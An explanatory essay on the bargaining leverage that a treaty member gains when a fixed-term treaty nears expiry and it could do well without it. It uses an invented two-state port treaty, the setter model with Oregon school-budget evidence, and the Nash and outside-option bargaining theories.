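# Bargaining leverage when a fixed-term treaty expires: the advantage of the party that can accept lapse

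## What happens when a treaty's term runs out

A fixed-term treaty ends on a stated date unless its parties extend it. Other treaties, such as the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines, have no end date. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), a survey of the law on how treaties end, gives two examples of fixed terms from nuclear arms control. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had a term of ten years, and the two states could agree to extend it by up to five more years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

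A fixed-term treaty lapses unless its members agree to extend it before the term runs out, so the approaching expiry date opens a negotiation even if no member wanted one. A member that is content with the treaty needs the consent of others to keep it, and a member that would do well without it can demand concessions in return for its consent. A few quantities determine how much that member can demand before the treaty is lost, and they are easiest to see in a small example.

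### A port shared by two states

Arden and Belmar, two invented neighbours, sign a ten-year treaty to run a port together. The treaty ends on the last day of the tenth year unless both governments agree in writing to extend it. The port brings in 20 million crowns a year, of which Arden receives 7 million and Belmar 13 million. Arden took the smaller share because it had no good harbour of its own and expected to make only 3 million a year without the treaty. By the ninth year, Arden has built a good harbour and expects to make 8 million a year if the treaty lapses. Belmar has built nothing and expects to make 2 million a year if it lapses.

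The reversion point is what happens automatically if the parties accept no proposal. For most fixed-term treaties it is lapse, which in this case closes the shared port. A member's lapse value is what it expects to have if the treaty lapses, which is 8 million a year for Arden and 2 million for Belmar. Neither will accept a renewal worth less to it than its lapse value. Each is also a veto member, meaning that the treaty cannot continue without its consent. In a treaty between two states, both are usually veto members. In a larger treaty, this depends on the renewal rule, which sets who must agree to an extension, when they must agree, and what applies if they do not.

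Suppose Belmar proposes a clean extension, one that leaves the terms unchanged. Arden refuses, because it would get 7 million a year under those terms and 8 million from lapse. The treaty can still survive, because the port is worth 20 million a year to the two states together, while their lapse values add up to 10 million. The difference of 10 million is the bargaining surplus, and any division that gives Arden at least 8 million and Belmar at least 2 million is at least as good for both as lapse. To keep the port open, Belmar must give up at least 1 million a year and might have to give up as much as 11 million. Where they settle in that range also depends on other factors, such as whether one of them is the setter, the only party that can make a proposal.

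If Arden's new harbour is much better, so that its lapse value is 19 million, the two lapse values add up to 21 million, which is more than the 20 million the shared port earns. Arden would still prefer a treaty that gave it the whole 20 million, but Belmar would not sign one that left it with nothing, because it would get 2 million from lapse. Arden now needs the treaty so much less that no division suits both parties, so the treaty ends and Arden can extract no concession from it.

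A member that prefers lapse to the present terms can win better ones by withholding consent, unless it prefers lapse to every set of terms the others could accept. In that case its refusal ends the treaty. Let V be the yearly value of the treaty, x Arden's present share, and a and b the lapse values of Arden and Belmar. Arden has reason to refuse an extension on the present terms when a > x, and a renewal that suits both exists only when a + b ≤ V. Arden has this leverage only when both conditions hold. Belmar can find it hard to tell whether the second one does, since Arden refuses to sign either way.

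If Arden never built a harbour, its lapse value is still 3. It may threaten to let the treaty lapse, and Belmar would then lose 11 million a year, but Arden would lose 4 million a year too, so Belmar has reason to doubt the threat. The International Space Station is closer to this case, because lapse would hurt every partner.

The value of a real treaty can seldom be stated as a sum of money. A lapse value is what a government expects to have without the treaty, and the government can get it wrong, misstate it on purpose or revise it after an election. The calculation also depends on the members being able to divide the gains as they please. If they cannot, because one side wants something that money does not replace, a treaty may lapse even though it is worth more in total than what the members would have without it.

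### Expiry is not withdrawal

A state can also end its own membership of a treaty before the term is up, which is called withdrawal or denunciation. Withdrawal differs from expiry in law and in who must act first, though news reports often confuse the two. According to Helfer, most withdrawal clauses require advance notice, usually of six or twelve months, and some forbid withdrawal in the first years. The state's duties continue in full until the notice period ends, and it remains answerable afterwards for any breach it committed before then. Under most clauses, the state does not have to give reasons. Arms control treaties are the notable exception. Under the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, a withdrawing state had to name the extraordinary events that it believed endangered its supreme interests, although it judged for itself whether they did.

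A state that gets the withdrawal procedure wrong remains a party to the treaty and may be in breach if it stops performing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General and the UN Human Rights Committee both concluded that it could not.

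To let the treaty expire, Arden doesn't have to send notice or name extraordinary events, and it breaks no promise. It only has to not sign an extension, so the party that wants the treaty to continue has to secure one. Blame is also harder to assign after a lapse, because each government can point to an offer the other rejected, whereas a withdrawal is a dated act by one state.

Withdrawal and lapse differ in another way when a treaty has many members, and this difference may matter more for bargaining. When one state withdraws, the treaty generally stays in force among the rest, whereas a lapse ends it for everybody. A member of a fishing treaty might be happy to leave while its neighbours go on limiting their catch, but fear the result if nobody had limits. That state could credibly threaten to withdraw, but its threat to let the treaty lapse would be weak.

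One may object that expiry adds little leverage, since most treaties allow withdrawal anyway. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a large random sample of agreements, and states use them to bargain. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and stopped funding them, to press the other members to change their conduct. It later rejoined both. Helfer also cites the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the 1990s, when the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and ratified the new World Trade Organization agreement in its place, which forced developing states to accept the whole package.

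Being able to do without a treaty gives a party some leverage under any treaty that allows exit. A fixed term adds a date on which members must consent again for the treaty to continue, so nobody has to take the drastic step of withdrawing first. States rarely take that step. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, states had denounced only 191 (3.5 per cent) even once. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats withdrawal clauses and sunset clauses (another name for end dates) as two ways of setting how hard it is for a state to leave, and on that view leaving is easiest when the treaty expires.

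The contrast weakens under some renewal rules. Some fixed terms carry a presumption of renewal, and many treaties between two states extend automatically if neither side objects. The reversion point is then continuation, so a state that wants the treaty to end has to object.

### How common fixed terms are

Most written agreements do not bind states permanently, although scholars of international relations long assumed that states make promises credible by binding themselves that way. The best evidence comes from the Continent of International Law dataset, assembled by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. As she explains in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), she took the agreements listed in the United Nations Treaty Series under headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order, and kept those that had at least two states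 as parties and dealt with conduct observable in principle. At least two trained coders then independently answered more than 500 questions about the design of each agreement.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that most of the 234 agreements in the full sample, which date from 1925 to 2004, are finite. The share varies widely by subject. In the 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reports that over 80 per cent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. Helfer relays figures from an earlier round of 146 agreements, in which 44 per cent of human rights agreements were finite, compared with nearly 80 per cent of economic agreements and two-thirds overall.

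The two-thirds figure is weighted towards economic agreements, which in this dataset cover money, investment, finance and farm commodities. Of the 145 agreements in the 2009 paper, 71 were economic, and the other three subjects had about 25 each. If the earlier round divided in much the same way, roughly three in five of its environmental and security agreements, taken together, must have had an end date. The figure is also a share of treaty texts, not of relationships between states. An agreement that its members extend counts once, but one that they renegotiate and replace counts as a new agreement, so a series of short treaties weighs more than a single long one.

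Koremenos attributes states' choice of an end date chiefly to uncertainty. When events outside anyone's control could shift the gains from a treaty, states prefer an acceptable fixed term and a chance to adjust, and tests on the dataset support this. Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which supported coffee prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. The members could agree only on a temporary division, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

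A joint AI lab is a proposed organisation in which several states together fund, govern and develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Its founders would face this same kind of uncertainty and might well choose a fixed term. By the expiry date, some members could probably carry on alone and others could not. Those that could would then be in the same position as Arden with its new harbour.

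### Whether a fixed term only postpones the hard bargaining

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two linked phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then have to keep it in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if cheating ends cooperation. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce because there is more to lose. But it also makes good initial terms more valuable, which gives each state an incentive to bargain harder and hold out longer.

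Treaties with an end date should therefore be quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested this in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. They found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. They concluded that negotiators face a trade-off, since a fixed term speeds up bargaining but the treaty may not last as long.

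The result fits the theory, but the comparison cannot prove that the end date sped up the negotiations, because states choose how long their treaties last. A routine sale of surplus grain between two governments is likely to have a short term and a short negotiation, while a human rights convention open to all states is likely to have neither. Statistical controls can remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

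A fixed-term treaty can be quicker to sign than a permanent one and still require as much bargaining over its life. If it takes half as long to negotiate, and each renewal takes as long as the first negotiation, then the first renewal brings the total time level with that of a permanent treaty, and the second exceeds it. Renewals may go faster, since the text already exists and a clean extension can be made by an exchange of letters. That depends on whether the dispute that the short term avoided has gone away in the meantime. In coffee, the dispute over export quotas returned, and the countries that had wanted flexibility gained from it, as Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 agreement. The figures do not show whether those countries gained by threatening to let the agreement lapse or merely because they were by then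 growing a larger share of the coffee.

The American food-aid agreements of the same period are a plainer case of leverage. The United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries under short agreements, four of them with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, and the quantities and conditions changed from one to the next. The buyer usually needed the food more than the United States needed that particular customer. Koremenos remarks that Washington could promise another agreement, or threaten to withhold one, to pursue its foreign policy aims in the receiving country.

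Bargaining at expiry differs from bargaining at signature. At signature, Arden had no harbour, and Belmar could hold it to 7 million crowns out of 20. Ten years later, in talks over the same port, Arden has a harbour and will not take less than 8 million. A short term favours whichever party expects to need the treaty less as time goes on. If Belmar had foreseen the harbour, it would have held out for a thirty-year term, and the treaty would have taken much longer to sign.

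## How a proposer profits from a bad fallback

Even after Arden has built its harbour, the two states together gain 10 million crowns a year by renewing the port treaty instead of letting it lapse. If only one state can make a proposal, and the other can only accept or refuse it, the proposer can claim nearly all of that gain. The standard model of this advantage comes from research on American school budgets.

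### The setter model

In many American school districts, a board or superintendent drafts next year's budget and the residents vote on it. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting produces the budget the median voter wants, because a rival could propose that budget and defeat any other. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a district where only the superintendent, called the setter, can propose a budget. The residents can only accept or reject it.

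Let E be the amount spent on schools, and let Vᵢ(E) measure how satisfied voter i is with that spending after paying the taxes for it. Preferences are single-peaked, which means that satisfaction rises until spending reaches the voter's ideal and falls after that. The setter wants the largest budget she can get, knows what every voter prefers, and makes one proposal. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a reversion level r, which the law fixes in advance, for example at zero or at last year's budget. Voter i votes yes if Vᵢ(E) ≥ Vᵢ(r), so the setter proposes the largest E that at least half the voters will accept.

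Suppose the decisive voter, whose yes gives the proposal its majority, has an ideal budget of 5 and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the reversion is 0, rejection leaves this voter 5 short of the ideal. A budget of 10 is also 5 away, so the setter can propose 10 and win. If the reversion is 3, rejection leaves the voter only 2 short, and the most the setter can win is 7. For any reversion r below 5, the approved budget is 10 − r, so each unit the law adds to the reversion reduces the budget by one unit. At a reversion of 5 or above, the voter wants no increase, so the setter cannot win one.

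This voter much prefers 5 to 10, but nobody can offer 5. At 10, the voter is no better off than with no school spending, so the setter has captured everything the voter stood to gain from having schools.

Romer and Rosenthal proved two general versions of this result. Here Q is a fallback, meaning what each voter would have after a rejection, and E*(Q) is the largest budget that can pass against it. Proposition 1 compares two fallbacks, Q₀ and Q₁, where no voter is worse off under Q₀ and at least one is better off. If the setter can win an increase against both, then E*(Q₀) ≤ E*(Q₁). This is because anyone who would accept a budget over Q₀ would also accept it over Q₁, which is no better for them, so every budget that passes against Q₀ also passes against Q₁.

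Proposition 2 covers the more common case in which voters disagree about which fallback is worse. Let r₁ and r₀ be two fallback budgets with r₁ < r₀ < Eₘ, where Eₘ is the median voter's ideal budget, and suppose tax shares stay the same whether the proposal passes or fails. Then E*(r₁) ≥ E*(r₀). A voter who prefers some larger budget to r₀ has an ideal budget above r₀, and so likes r₁ even less. Lowering the fallback therefore never loses the setter a vote. If the fallback is at or above Eₘ, no majority prefers a larger budget, and the setter can do no better than the fallback.

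One example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one first. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper.

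Romer and Rosenthal also applied the idea to expiry dates. In the 1970s Congress was considering "sunset" legislation, under which federal programmes would have to be reauthorised at least every five years, with each review starting from a budget of zero. Supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal suggested that the law might instead raise spending on programmes most legislators wanted to keep, since an agency could make Congress choose between the agency's own figure and nothing. This went beyond their formal model, and it depends on the agency keeping control of the proposal. A committee with the time and the will to write its own budget would avoid that choice.

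### Evidence from Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to meeting the model's conditions. Each district could levy a set amount without asking its voters, but needed to win a vote to levy more. This fallback amount was based on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. Many districts could levy nothing without a vote, while others could levy enough to run their schools. Superintendents in the 1970s had no influence over these amounts, so the differences between districts were largely an accident of history.

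In September 1987, The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported that schools had actually closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused the money to run them.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, estimated how much the threat of closure raised proposed school budgets, using budget votes in 111 Oregon districts for the school year 1971–72. Their statistical model related the size of the proposals to household income, the local tax cost of a dollar of school spending, the number of pupils per family and the fallback. They estimated that schools could not stay open on a fallback below about $211 per pupil. Districts with fallbacks just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than otherwise similar districts with fallbacks just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent,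 so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Above the threshold, a fallback 10 per cent higher went with a proposal nearly 2 per cent higher, although Proposition 2 implies that the proposal should be lower. Ladha and colleagues allowed for this possibility, because the effect can go either way when the setter is unsure who will vote. Their data are good evidence that the prospect of closed schools raised budgets, but much weaker evidence that every small improvement in the fallback lowers them.

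They also found that voters behaved as if state aid did not exist. The aid averaged about $229 per pupil, which alone exceeded the threshold. If voters had counted it, they would have seen that nearly every district's fallback was enough to keep the schools open. Many superintendents therefore benefited from voters' belief that the fallback was worse than it was. A government can misjudge its lapse value in the same way.

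Forty-two of the 111 districts lost their first vote that year. Nineteen of the 42 then proposed the same amount again or slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2 per cent, which suggests that superintendents were not learning from defeat what voters would accept. Twenty-five of the 42 nevertheless won on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure came nearer, more supporters turned out and some opponents may have changed their minds.

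In May 1987 Oregon voters changed the fallback by authorising districts to levy property taxes up to the last amount voters had approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Under this "safety net", a district whose budget was rejected between 1987 and 1990 kept at least the previous year's spending in dollars, where before 1987 it had often been left with little or nothing. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used the change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

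This test avoids a problem with the earlier one, in which districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their budgets decades later. The 1987 reform changed the fallback for the same districts. But it covered the whole state at once, so anything else that changed in Oregon in those years could have affected the result. The economy had been sluggish, for instance, and voters were already resisting higher school taxes.

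Events in individual districts fit the finding. Within months of the reform, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net. Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all school sports. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that the number of districts on the safety net had risen to 48 by May 1989. One of them, Josephine County, had $800,000 less revenue than two years before and no longer employed any teachers of art, music or physical education. Voters could now refuse an increase without closing the schools, and many did. The simple model does not predict these refusals, because a setter who knew the voters' preferences would have asked for less and won. Perhaps the superintendents had not yet adjusted to their weaker position, or needed the money too much to ask for less.

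### How far a monopoly on proposals goes

Rosenthal (1990), who helped create the setter model, acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that it places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. One of its stronger assumptions is that voters accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than the fallback. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the setter's power in laboratory experiments where only one participant could make proposals to a voting group. In theory, she should have obtained her favorite of the outcomes that could defeat the status quo. The monopoly gave her a strong bargaining position, but she could not impose that outcome on the group. A real setter facing the voter whose ideal is 5 and whose fallback is 0 would therefore probably win more than 5 but less than 10.

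Bargaining over a treaty also differs from a school vote in that a majority is often not enough. Suppose three states are setting the budget of a joint organisation, which falls to 0 if they do not agree. Their ideal budgets are 3, 5 and 9. If each dislikes overspending as much as underspending, they will accept at most 6, 10 and 18 respectively. A setter who needs two votes can get 10, but one who needs all three can get only 6. If the budget instead reverts to 3, the first state already has its ideal and will reject any increase. The setter could still get 7 by majority vote, but under unanimity that one state can block her.

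The other difference is that treaties seldom give one government the sole right to make proposals. If Belmar sends Arden a draft that Arden dislikes, Arden can send back its own. But one state can still come close to a monopoly on proposals, for example if it controls a draft so complicated that the others have no time to write an alternative before the treaty expires.

### Setter power and veto power

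As an expiry date approaches, a setter can gain when lapse would be bad for the others, because they will accept worse terms to avoid it. A veto member can instead gain when lapse would be good for itself, because the others must then offer it more.

The port treaty shows how the two can differ. The shared port earns 20 million crowns a year, and Belmar would have 2 million without it. The table shows how the states would in theory divide the income if one of them could make a single final offer, first when Arden has no harbour and then when it has one.

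| Who makes the offer | Arden's lapse value is 3 million | Arden's lapse value is 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar | Arden 3, Belmar 17 | Arden 8, Belmar 12 |
| Arden | Arden 18, Belmar 2 | Arden 18, Belmar 2 |

The new harbour is worth 5 million a year to Arden when Belmar makes the offer, because Belmar has to match it. When Arden makes the offer, the harbour adds nothing, since Arden takes everything above Belmar's 2 million with or without it. To improve its terms then, Arden would have to make lapse worse for Belmar. A government seeking better terms at renewal should therefore work out which kind of power it has before deciding whether to spend money on its own alternatives. It may have both, as the United States did in its food-aid agreements.

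Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied bargaining in which no member has a monopoly on proposals. In each round of their model, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of 1. If the proposal fails, talks may continue or end, and if they end, each member receives its own fallback. In one example, two of the three members have a fallback of 0 and the third has a fallback of ½, and each failed proposal ends the talks with probability ⅓.

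Under unanimity, the member with the good fallback expects ⅔ and the other two expect ⅙ each. Making the proposal is worth ⅙ to whoever does it, while the good fallback is worth ½ to its owner regardless of who proposes. If a single rejection always ended the talks, the proposer would take the whole surplus of ½, as in the setter model. As breakdown after a rejection becomes less likely, the proposer's setter power shrinks towards zero, but the veto power that comes from the good fallback keeps its full value.

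Majority rule reverses the advantage. A proposer now needs only one other vote, and the member with the good fallback demands the most for its vote, so the other two leave it out whenever they propose. That member expects only ¼, less than the ⅜ that each of the others expects and less than the ½ it would have had if the talks had broken down. A high lapse value gets a member better terms only if the others cannot go on without its consent.

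Miller and colleagues tested these predictions with 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three. The fallbacks always added up to 60 tokens, so agreement was always worth 40 tokens more than breakdown. Under unanimity, the player with the best fallback earned the most, as predicted. Under majority rule, the others left that player out more often, but this significantly lowered the player's expected earnings only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60.

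Unanimity also made agreement much harder to reach. When all three players had a fallback of 20, first proposals passed 77 per cent of the time under majority rule and 46 per cent under unanimity. When the fallbacks were 0, 20 and 40, the rates were 78 per cent under majority rule and 30 per cent under unanimity. Treaty members whose payoffs from lapse have become unequal are in a similar position to the players with unequal fallbacks, though governments have more time, more at stake and more chance to talk than students exchanging offers by computer.

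### A setter who can keep proposing

In the setter model, the fallback matters because there is only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that it may not matter when the setter makes a series of proposals. In the paper's model, a proposal that passes becomes the new default, and the setter then makes another. The default left after a fixed number of rounds takes effect. Voters foresee later proposals, and the setter cannot commit in advance to what she will propose. She still gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original default, if there are enough rounds and the issue is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

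Their introductory example has four policies, which the setter ranks in the order w, x, y, z. Three voters with the following rankings would fit the example.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z and there are three rounds. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and all three proposals pass, although every voter prefers z to w. In the last round, the setter replaces the default with the best policy for her that a majority prefers to it, so z becomes y, y becomes x, and x becomes w. In the first round, voters can foresee that accepting y will lead to w after two more rounds and rejecting it will lead to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y.

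The school budget example still holds, because a single budget figure is not manipulable. With a reversion of 0, the setter wins a budget of 10 in the first round, and no majority will then support anything higher, however many rounds remain. Most treaties are more complicated. Ali and colleagues show that an issue with at least three independent dimensions is almost always manipulable, and that any issue becomes manipulable if the setter can add money transfers. A renewal that covers contributions, voting shares and access to facilities would easily qualify.

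Most treaties do not meet the condition on the voting rule. When the members are dividing money, the setter takes the share of someone whose vote she does not need and gives a little of it to the others so that they vote yes. In the next round she does the same to someone else. With n voters, of whom q must agree, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. That is at most three rounds if five of nine voters must agree, and at most nine if eight must agree. If all nine must agree, no number of rounds is enough, because she needs every vote.

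Giving every member a veto also makes extra rounds useless to the setter. If all the members prefer a second proposal to the first, and all preferred the first to letting the treaty lapse, then they all prefer the second to lapse, and the setter could have proposed it at the start. This does not hold under majority rule, because the members who prefer the second proposal to the first may not be the same members who preferred the first to lapse. Under unanimity, a member can also vote no in every round and end up with lapse, so the setter can never leave any member worse off than lapse would.

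The model also assumes that the setter keeps her monopoly on proposals in every round, which is even less likely between governments than a monopoly on one final offer. Its assumption of a known final date suits fixed-term treaties well. If talks could go on forever, the setter in the four-policy example would get only y, because voters would refuse a step to x that they knew would lead on to w. An expiry date lets her stop at a point she chooses, and Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter may gain from creating a deadline where none exists.

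Some treaties give only certain members a veto. The same reasoning suggests that a setter with enough rounds could then take most of what the members without a veto had, while the members with a veto would keep at least their lapse value. Members without a veto could still withdraw from most treaties, a protection that an outvoted legislator lacks.

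## When a good fallback wins concessions and when it ends the treaty

Treaties seldom give one member sole control of the proposals, so a member should usually get more than it would if only the other side could propose, and less than it would if it alone could. The standard estimate of how much it gets comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which derives a solution from a few general assumptions about rational bargainers.

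### Splitting the surplus

Suppose members A and B are renewing a treaty worth V a year to the two of them together, and they can divide V as they like. A's lapse value is a and B's is b, so the bargaining surplus is V − a − b. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their lapse values. If A receives x, that product is (x − a)(V − x − b). The two factors add up to V − a − b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains half the surplus, and A receives a + (V − a − b)/2.

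The table shows this calculation for V = 100 and b = 10. It also shows what A would get if one member could make a single final offer, as in the setter model.

| A's lapse value | Surplus | A's share if only B proposes | A's share under an equal split | A's share if only A proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 55 | 90 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| 95 | −5 | Treaty lapses | Treaty lapses | Treaty lapses |

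The equal split is halfway between what A gets when B alone proposes and what A gets when A alone proposes. When A's lapse value rises from 20 to 50, its share rises by 15, half of that increase. But A's gain from renewing the treaty rather than letting it lapse shrinks from 35 to 20, and so does B's. If A's lapse value were 89, A would get 89.5 and B 10.5, and each would be only half a unit better off than under lapse. A therefore gets its best terms just short of the point where the treaty ends, where a small error in either side's estimate of the treaty's value can end it.

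In the model, the members lose very little from such an error. When A's lapse value is 95, the two together have 105 without the treaty and 100 with it, so they are jointly better off letting it lapse. The losers may be outsiders, such as the neighbours of two states that stop limiting their weapons.

### The smallest concession that saves the treaty

Nash's formula models the talks as if the members had no existing treaty. At renewal they do have one, and the simplest proposal is to extend it unchanged. Suppose the present terms give A 40 and B 60.

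If A's lapse value is 20, A prefers a clean extension to lapse. It may still ask for more, but it would lose 20 a year by refusing to extend. If its lapse value is 50, A prefers lapse to a clean extension but would accept better terms. B must then raise A's share by at least 10, the difference between A's lapse value and the value of its present terms. B could raise it by as much as 50 and still do no worse than under lapse, and an equal split of the surplus would raise it by 30. If A's lapse value is 95, A would refuse even if B gave up everything except the 10 it would get from lapse.

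The smallest concession that would keep A in the treaty depends on how A's fallback compares with its present terms, not on A's general strength. If lapse is worth 50 to A, it can demand a concession when its present share is 40 but not when it is 60. A state that bargained well at signature may therefore gain nothing from a much better fallback at the first renewal.

A and B therefore cannot both prefer lapse to the present terms if the treaty is worth saving. If A would have more than 40 without it and B more than 60, their lapse values add up to more than 100 and there is no surplus. When both governments say they would be better off without a treaty, either one of them is wrong or bluffing, or the treaty should end. The exception is a treaty whose present terms waste something, for example by requiring two sets of inspections where one would do. A new draft could then leave both sides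 better off than lapse would, even if the old one leaves both worse off.

It is less clear whether A can win anything when its lapse value is only 20. An equal split of the gains from renewal would give A 55, which is 15 more than it has now. The reasoning is that A would lose 20 a year if the treaty lapsed and B would lose 50, so B should be willing to make concessions to avoid lapse. But A would be threatening something that also hurts itself, and bargaining theorists disagree about whether such a fallback should count.

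### The outside-option principle

In Nash's solution, every improvement in A's fallback raises A's share, even if the fallback is far worse than any deal A would sign. Under the outside-option principle, by contrast, an outside option changes the usual division only when it is binding, and a party whose payoff it improves then receives exactly what the option is worth (Abreu and Manea 2025, *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*). A member that expects 50 from staying in the talks gains nothing by threatening to leave for 30, because the other side knows the member would rather stay.

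The principle comes from Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) sets out along with its extensions. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. Each rejection delays agreement by one round, which multiplies the value of any deal by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Let m be the share that a proposer can get. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get m one round later. That is worth δm now, so the responder accepts δm and nothing less. The two shares add up to 1, so m + δm = 1 and m = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.53 and the responder about 0.47. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and each share approaches one half.

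Now suppose a responder who has refused an offer can also leave for good and collect e. If e is less than δ/(1 + δ), the share the responder would get without this option, leaving is worse than accepting, and the proposer can ignore the possibility. If e is larger, the proposer has to offer e and keeps 1 − e.

If the treaty is worth 100, delays are very short and neither side gets anything during the talks, A would therefore get the larger of 50 and its outside option, as long as B's outside option is small. The table compares this with Nash's solution, again with B getting 10 if there is no deal.

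| What A has without a deal | A's share if both fallbacks count in full | A's share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 50 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 95 | No deal | No deal |

Under both theories, the treaty ends when no deal can give each side at least what it could have without one. The theories differ in how much a better fallback earns a party while a deal is still possible. If A spends money to improve its fallback from 20 to 50, it gets 15 more a year under Nash's solution and nothing more under the outside-option principle. A further improvement from 50 to 70 earns A another 10 under Nash's solution and the full 20 under the principle.

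The principle depends on details of the procedure. In the model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses that party's offer, the model has several equilibria (outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its strategy). These differ in whether the other side believes a party that calls its offer final. An offer that arrives a few hours before a treaty expires creates much the same situation. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein were also worried that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though from a model that was not quite comparable.

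### When talks can resume after lapse

The theory that applies to a treaty depends on what its members would be doing if they failed to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two reasons why bargainers settle, impatience and fear that the talks will break down. Each reason leads to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle in any one round is very small, but what each side would have without a deal means something different in each case.

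The later paper with Osborne separates three ways of failing to agree. The talks can drag on forever, an outside event can end them, or one side can walk out to take its best alternative elsewhere. If the cost of waiting pushes the parties to settle, the right baseline for Nash's solution is what each side has while the talks drag on. In wage talks during a strike, for example, the baseline is what the workers and the employer each receive while the strike lasts. If the risk of a breakdown pushes the parties to settle, the baseline is what each would have after the breakdown. What a party could get by walking out sets a minimum that the deal must give it, but is not part of the baseline.

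If members can sign a new treaty a year after the old one lapses, the lapse is much like a strike, during which the two sides can keep bargaining. In the port treaty, Arden's new harbour would earn 8 million crowns a year from the day after lapse, whether or not Arden was still negotiating with Belmar. That income therefore belongs in the baseline, and any increase in it raises Arden's share. If Arden earns 8 million and Belmar 2 million during the talks, splitting the remaining 10 million equally gives Arden 13 million of the port's 20 million.

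Suppose Arden had instead built nothing, and its alternative was to send all its trade through a third state, Calder, under an exclusive thirty-year contract also worth 8 million a year. Signing would mean giving up on Belmar for good, so while the talks lasted Arden would have only the 3 million a year it could make without a harbour. An equal split would then give it 10.5 million. The contract is worth less than that, so it would add nothing to Arden's share. Arden's lapse value is 8 million in both versions, but the harbour would get it 2.5 million a year more in the negotiation. A fallback that a state can use while it keeps talking gives it more leverage than an equally valuable one that commits it elsewhere.

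A lapse can also be final. If a joint organisation sells its buildings and its staff take other jobs, its members may have nothing left to renew. Lapse is then a breakdown, and every improvement in a member's lapse value again strengthens that member's bargaining position, provided neither side can arrange to make the last offer before the deadline.

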